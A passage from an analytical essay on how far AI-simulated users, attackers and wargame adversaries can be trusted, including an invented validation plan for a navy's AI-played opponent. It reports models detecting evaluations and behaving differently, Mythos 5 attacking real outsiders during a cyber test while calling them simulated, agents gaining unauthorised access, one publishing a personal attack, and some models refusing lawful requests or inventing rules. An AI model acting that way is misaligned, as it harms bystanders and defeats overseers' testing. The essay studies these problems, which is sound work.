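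Success rates won't reveal every fault in a simulator either. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes simulated users who give a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes a step the task was meant to test. It found that the simulated users' most common failure had almost no effect on the agent's score.

Training models specifically to simulate users helps in some respects. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used SimulatorArena's 909 conversations between people and AI assistants, and found that trained simulators' ratings followed human ratings more closely than those of models that were only prompted. But the four specialised simulators in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study were generally less realistic than ordinary models, apparently because they struggled to follow complicated instructions.

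### Targets of persuasion

A persuasion test with a simulated target measures how far the target's opinion moves, so an unrealistic target makes the result wrong. The error could go in either direction, since in the survey experiments discussed earlier, GPT-4 exaggerated the effects of messages and Claude Sonnet 5.5 understated an effect on beliefs.

If these errors carried over, a test with GPT-4 as the target would make a model look twice as persuasive as it is, while one with Sonnet 5.5 would make it look about a fifth as persuasive. But the experiments used fixed messages, whereas a model that argues with someone for half an hour can adapt to their objections. A simulated person's tendency to agree might then matter more. As in those experiments, simulated targets may be more useful for comparing arguments than for measuring how dangerous a persuasive model is.

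### Automated and human attackers

Safety testers also try to get a model to give harmful answers that its rules forbid. A successful attack counts even if the automated attacker doesn't behave like a real one, because the answer is equally dangerous whoever obtained it. Realism matters when the attacks fail, because the model may be safe or the attacker may be less skilled or less persistent than a real one.

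Developers and governments report the results of such tests using different measures, such as how often a model refuses and how long testers need to get around its safety rules. OpenAI, which uses automated attacks to improve its safeguards, says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time UK AISI's human testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

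These figures cannot show whether automated attackers are as good as human ones, because one is a share of a fixed set and the other is the time experts took when they could adapt. A high refusal rate can also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 59 percent of the time. A direct comparison would give human and automated attackers the same model and amount of time, then count how many different failures each found.

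### Does the tested model believe the person is real?

Even a perfect imitation of a person can give a misleading result if the tested model recognises that it is in a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

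A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that. Anthropic also looked for signs of evaluation awareness inside Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company linked such signs to a particular choice by the model in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

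A model's suspicions can bias a test in either direction. If the model thinks the people and computers around it are simulated, it may do things it would avoid if someone could get hurt, so the test will overestimate how often it misbehaves. It may instead suspect that researchers are checking its conduct and behave better than usual, in which case the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves.

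Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios to test whether models doing a cybersecurity exercise would attack outsiders who had no part in it. Mythos 5 tried this in 60 percent of runs, and its reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 percent. Later Claude models tried it in at most 1 percent, but they were much more likely to suspect a test, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 32 percent of runs, but it stated in 89 percent that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its rate might have been lower in a real network.

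A model might behave well in 1,000 runs but write in 960 of them that it suspects a test. If that suspicion could explain its good behaviour, only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Forty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 7 percent, while 1,000 would have ruled out any rate above 0.3 percent. Even the 40 may be misleading, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

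Asking the model whether it believes the simulated people are real doesn't solve the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in simulated replays of a real incident, six of seven models often continued an attack in situations where they answered, when asked separately, that it would harm real people.

### Making tests more convincing

Anthropic measures realism by checking how often a judge model mistakes a simulated transcript for a real one. If the judge compares one of each, a perfect simulation would fool it half the time. In scenarios that tested for cheating on coding tasks, Petri's transcripts fooled the judge 4.6 percent of the time. Giving the auditor the instructions, tools and code from real deployments raised this to 32.8 percent. Anthropic found this measure more reliable than counting how often models mention being tested, though the judge may notice different clues than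 the tested model does.

Better details helped less when the situation itself was implausible or the stakes were very high. Even perfect details might not keep a model from suspecting a test. Suppose that in 10,000 tests and 100 real conversations, a model meets an employer who is hiding a fatal accident. If the tests look exactly like the real conversations, each conversation still has a 99 percent chance of being a test, so the model would be right to suspect one.

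For more ordinary behaviour, testers can start from what real people do. UK AISI did this in June 2026 with RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI. The test draws on the ways real users ask about this in five languages.

### A network with nobody defending it

Some tests have no opponent. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run. But nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

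The result shows that the models could find and follow a route through a well-protected network, but not how often they would succeed against a company whose staff were watching. If an attack took ten steps and defenders had a 10 percent chance of stopping each one, a model that always succeeded when no one was watching would succeed about 35 percent of the time.

AI attackers may not have become better at avoiding detection as their other skills improved. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another set of cybersecurity tests, the model succeeded in 100 percent of simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 52 percent on evasion tests, compared with 51 percent for Sol. It also failed to carry out any successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

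A failure on an undefended network is easier to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into UK AISI's network, which had no defenders, and adding them would only have made its task harder.

### Possible failures and their frequency

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave. An unrealistic simulated person is a bigger problem for the second kind. A model that deceives a simulated employer is capable of that deception, but if it believed the employer was fictional, it might not deceive a real one.

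Such failures are still worth taking seriously because, as recent incidents show, models can be wrong about who is real. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test with internet access, Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as part of the exercise. Its unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and that these reasons always supported continuing with the task. They recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says nothing is real.

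Anthropic makes a related point about its own simulations, in which researchers look for harmful behaviour by AI agents. It cites a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

We still can't infer how often a model will fail in ordinary use from how often it fails in a test. Mythos 5's 60 percent rate of attacking outsiders comes from scenarios in which it had already tried and failed to solve a difficult problem, and the test doesn't measure how common such situations are in real use. If one real task in 1,000 were like that and the model behaved the same way, it would attack outsiders in 6 tasks out of 10,000. If only one in 100,000 were, it would do so in 6 out of a million.

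Estimating the frequency requires records of what models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests, training and other internal work. The search found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, and no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give far too low a rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to reach a real system. A useful estimate would also need a count of the opportunities.

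## How much evidence does each use require?

How much evidence we need that an AI-played opponent is realistic depends on what people will do with the results. The opponent can be useful without copying the real actor faithfully. One that makes a few odd moves may still give young officers good practice, but the same moves could mislead a president who is deciding whether to strike.

Defence ministries already apply this principle to other simulations. The Pentagon defines accreditation as official certification that a model or simulation, with its data, is acceptable for a specific purpose. Accrediting a flight simulator for practising landings doesn't accredit it for estimating how often pilots crash. For an AI-played opponent, the accreditation should name the target actor, the kind of crisis, the decision at stake, and the exact model and prompt.

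| Use | Cost of an error | What has to be right | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training players | Bad habits, which instructors can correct | Plausible moves that respond to the players | Trainees later do as well against a human red team as people who trained against one |
| Finding overlooked possibilities | Wasted time, or false confidence that the list is complete | The range of actions | Short lists that include real decisions specialists had missed |
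| Comparing plans | Choosing the worse plan | How behaviour changes from one plan to another | Correct reactions in past cases, and the same ranking with other prompts, other models and some human teams |
| Estimating how likely a response is | Accepting a risk much larger than the estimate | How often the actor takes each action | Many forecasts, recorded in advance, that beat the base rate |
| Advising during a crisis | Possibly war, with no time to check | All of the above, for this actor under pressure | A record of accurate forecasts, and proof that officials decide better with the system than without it |

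### From training to crisis advice

Face validity is most useful in training, where the opponent mainly has to keep the game believable. But if the opponent always backs down when it sees a warship, trainees may learn that warships are safe to send. Facing several different opponents would reduce that risk. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders develop intuition through practice, and that it erodes when they defer to AI or rely on the same models as everyone else. This is a stronger argument against letting AI make the trainees' decisions than against letting it play their enemy.

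Predictive validity matters least when the AI opponent is used to find overlooked possibilities, because people will examine each suggestion anyway. Researchers can test the opponent on little-known past decisions that surprised specialists and check whether its suggestions include what the government did. They should limit the number of suggestions, since a long enough list will include almost anything.

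An AI opponent used to compare plans has to react correctly to the differences between them. If it is equally timid against every plan, the ranking may still be correct, but if it is timid only toward warships, the comparison will favour whichever plan uses them. Even a supplier, Scale AI, wants better evidence. Its *Agentic Warfare* urges the Pentagon to run comparisons and warns that senior leaders otherwise lack "credible proof" of which tools improve planning.

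Probabilities are much harder to validate. Suppose an AI-played opponent gives a 10 percent chance to responses that happen 20 percent of the time. Researchers would need about 86 such forecasts with known outcomes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error, and few governments face that many comparable crises.

Officials also have little time to question the answer during a crisis. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argues in *AI Decision Support Systems* that time pressure makes a system's recommendations hard to verify, and that the system has already shaped officials' options before they start to choose. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, likewise argues that keeping a "human in the loop" does not remove the dangers. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests models on military doctrine, found them more reliable at picking out facts than at weighing competing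 values and deciding. Some models invented rules to justify an action, and others refused lawful requests. The paper calls it premature to use general-purpose models for military decision support without further controls.

### Matlin and Riedl's demand for a safety case

In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (July 2026), Matlin and Riedl argue that no wargame run with language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, and it is auditable if outsiders can check it.

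Their main concern is that language models can control both what a player attempts and what then happens in the game. They identify five failure modes, which mean roughly the following:

- Decision laundering: people treat a choice as the finding of a wargame when it really came from the prompt or the model. A staff that favours escorts could write a persona that backs down from them, then cite the game as support.
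- Adjudication opacity: nobody can tell why the umpire ruled as it did.
- Role collapse: the model stops playing its actor and falls back on its usual answers, as Mistral 7B did when it turned to diplomacy against its instructions.
- Escalation-through-adjudication: the umpire's account of events makes a conflict worse than the players' orders did.
- Failure of strategic imagination: the players keep to familiar moves, and the game misses the one that would have surprised the planners.

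Only role collapse and the failure of imagination mainly concern the players, so even a perfectly faithful opponent would not make a game safe to rely on. Matlin and Riedl think ordinary benchmarks cannot establish safety here either. For now, they would use open-ended wargames to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions.

Requiring a safety case of this kind seems right for comparing plans, estimating probabilities and giving advice in a crisis, but too strict for a list of suggestions that analysts will check by other means. One objection is that governments have long used human wargames without such a case. But people can question human players and umpires about their reasons, and a human game does not produce a thousand results that look like independent evidence.

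### Twelve papers among 79,954

Anyone writing a safety case would find little published work to draw on. For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) searched 79,954 records published from 2018 to April 2026 for evaluations of AI in foreign policy and found 12 relevant papers. Five, including the studies by Lamparth's and Rivera's teams, tested models on real-world foreign policy or military questions. The other seven used strategy games such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization*.

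The count of 12 is probably too low. Pozniak and Sania cite the foreign-policy benchmark by Jensen's team but do not include it in the 12. They relied on titles and abstracts, and used language models to help classify the 1,370 most promising records. They also checked 500 records that their search had rejected and found no relevant papers. If those 500 were a random sample, the result is compatible with about 470 missed papers among the other rejected records. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that secret government tests would not appear in their search.

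One proposal is to test models on bounded tasks instead of asking whether they are good at foreign policy. These tasks include mapping an actor's interests and constraints, spotting signs of escalation, generating options and checking whether a state is keeping an agreement. For each task, researchers would specify what they can score directly, what experts must judge and what nobody can settle. They would then compare people alone, the model alone and people working with the model. This comparison is necessary for crisis advice because it would show whether officials decide better with the model or merely defer to it.

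Bounded tasks work well for testing a model's list of options, but less well for testing how it plays an adversary, which also requires responding to each new move. Green's role-players did better than people who only thought about the roles, so a model could pass every separate task and still play the whole crisis badly.

### The case for many cheap runs

Supporters of AI wargaming reply that human games have serious limits too. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the opening scenario can decide the result. If a game starts with China committed to war and American forces out of position, "China always wins." A team that can afford only one or two games cannot try many other openings.

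Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargaming practitioner, recommends running a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions and enemy actions before the human players sit down. If a path occurs in 1 percent of games, two human games have only a 2 percent chance of showing it, while 1,000 AI games would almost certainly show it. This works only if the model can produce that path. Even then, the path's frequency in the simulation is not an estimate of its real-world probability. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) leaves it to people to decide which results are insights and which are artefacts.

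Developers have already made such games much faster to build. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes connecting language models to AFSIM, which the American military uses to simulate weapons and battles. The laboratory built a game with two friendly players and one enemy, each of whom could be a person or a model. It has got a new scenario running in less than two weeks, and it hopes to cut the time needed to plan and run a game from months to days. Bob Chalmers, the project's technical lead, imagines an AI helping a commander compare "thousands of variations" of a plan instead of a few.

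APL reports that a model can do the human analyst's job of writing plans for AFSIM and examining the results. It does not report whether the enemy player chose what a real enemy would, and accrediting AFSIM's simulated missiles and ships would not show that either. APL plans to have the system interpret the players' motives. Chalmers considers this critical if commanders are to trust the system, but a convincing explanation of a decision is not evidence that the decision was realistic. Kevin Mather, who leads the work, accepts that in-person games have advantages digital ones lack.

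League and Dawson want to calibrate AI players before relying on them, and they also see a need for more experiments than human players could complete. Their case is strongest for research on the AI players themselves.

### What people do together

Cohen's objection that mirroring human decisions is not enough also applies to how people interact. Human players may arrive with a grudge against the organiser or a preference for certain other players. They also forget in patterns that nobody knows how to reproduce, and even well-informed players know much less than a language model. In her experience, professional wargames are more about how people reach decisions than about who wins.

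A grudge against the organiser doesn't help predict what a foreign government will do, so a planner might be glad to lose it. But governments have rivalries of their own, and a simulation that accurately reproduces how each minister behaves could still misrepresent what the cabinet decides. The simulated groups agreed far more often than human ones, which suggests that this is a real problem. Researchers can test for it by comparing what groups decide as well as what their members do.

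Panda and Reddie think it is a category error to call a game played only by models a wargame, because wargames are a method for studying how people think. They give the example of studying whether working in a team makes players more or less aggressive. An AI-played opponent may still be useful in such a study, but people have to make the decisions being studied.

### A validation plan for one adversary

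The adversary here is the government from the survey-ship example, given the invented name Kestria. A navy wants to use an AI-played Kestria to compare sending survey ships with and without naval escorts. The navy has logs of 900 encounters, and in each one Kestria either protested or sent patrol boats.

1. The navy writes down the purpose. A pass will cover escort plans in these waters, but not the odds of war or advice during a crisis.
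2. Before running anything, researchers draw three random sets of 200 encounters, each with 100 escorted ships and 100 unescorted ones. They seal two sets for later.
3. They disguise names, dates and places, and replace any encounter that the model can still identify.
4. Twenty teams of officers and regional specialists play Kestria in ten encounters each, using the same briefings as the model.
5. The model plays every encounter 20 times. Researchers repeat this with reworded prompts, a reversed menu, a translated briefing and two other developers' models.
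6. Eight specialists who did not help to write the prompt judge how likely Kestria would be to give each order. They don't know whether an order came from Kestria, the AI, a human team or the AI playing an unnamed state.
7. The navy sets the pass marks before anyone sees the results. Missing one means failure.

The most important measure is how much an escort changes Kestria's behaviour. Kestria sent patrol boats to 30 of the 100 unescorted ships and 70 of the 100 escorted ones, a rise of 40 percentage points. The planners say an error of 20 points could change their choice. With 200 encounters, the 90 percent confidence interval extends about 11 points either way, so the AI's figure has to be within 9 points of Kestria's for the whole interval to fit inside the 20-point margin.

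The table gives invented results for the model and for a later update. For simplicity, Kestria's figures are the same in both sets of encounters.

| Measure | Pass mark | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in patrol boats when a ship has an escort (Kestria: 40 points) | 31 to 49 points | 35 | 25 |
| Largest change in that rise after a change of wording, menu order or language | At most 10 points | 6 | 8 |
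| Better plan according to the two other models | Same plan | Same | Same |
| Matches with Kestria's actual moves (human teams: 56%) | At least 46% | 57% | 55% |
| Orders that raters consider likely (real orders: 72%, unnamed state: 41%) | At least 62% | 70% | 74% |

The original model passes, but the navy did not assign its escorts at random. If it sent them mainly when tension was high, Kestria may have been reacting to the tension rather than the escorts. Researchers can look for encounters where engine trouble made an escort drop out. If Kestria sent patrol boats to the ships left without an escort as often as to escorted ones, the escort probably made little difference. The AI should then react just as little when researchers remove the escort from a briefing and leave everything else the same.

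When the developer updates the model, the researchers open the second set of encounters and repeat the tests. They need new cases because the team may have adjusted its prompt to suit the old ones, and because test items can leak into training data, as Pozniak and Sania warn. An update that improves the model's reasoning may not improve its imitation of the actor. *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation* (2026) found that models using their built-in reasoning in simulated negotiations tended to settle on outcomes dominated by authority.

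The updated model writes more convincing orders than the original and matches almost as many of Kestria's moves, but it reacts too weakly to escorts, so it fails. The navy can keep the original for escort plans if the developer still offers it. Otherwise the navy goes back to human teams, and the updated model can at most suggest moves for them to consider.
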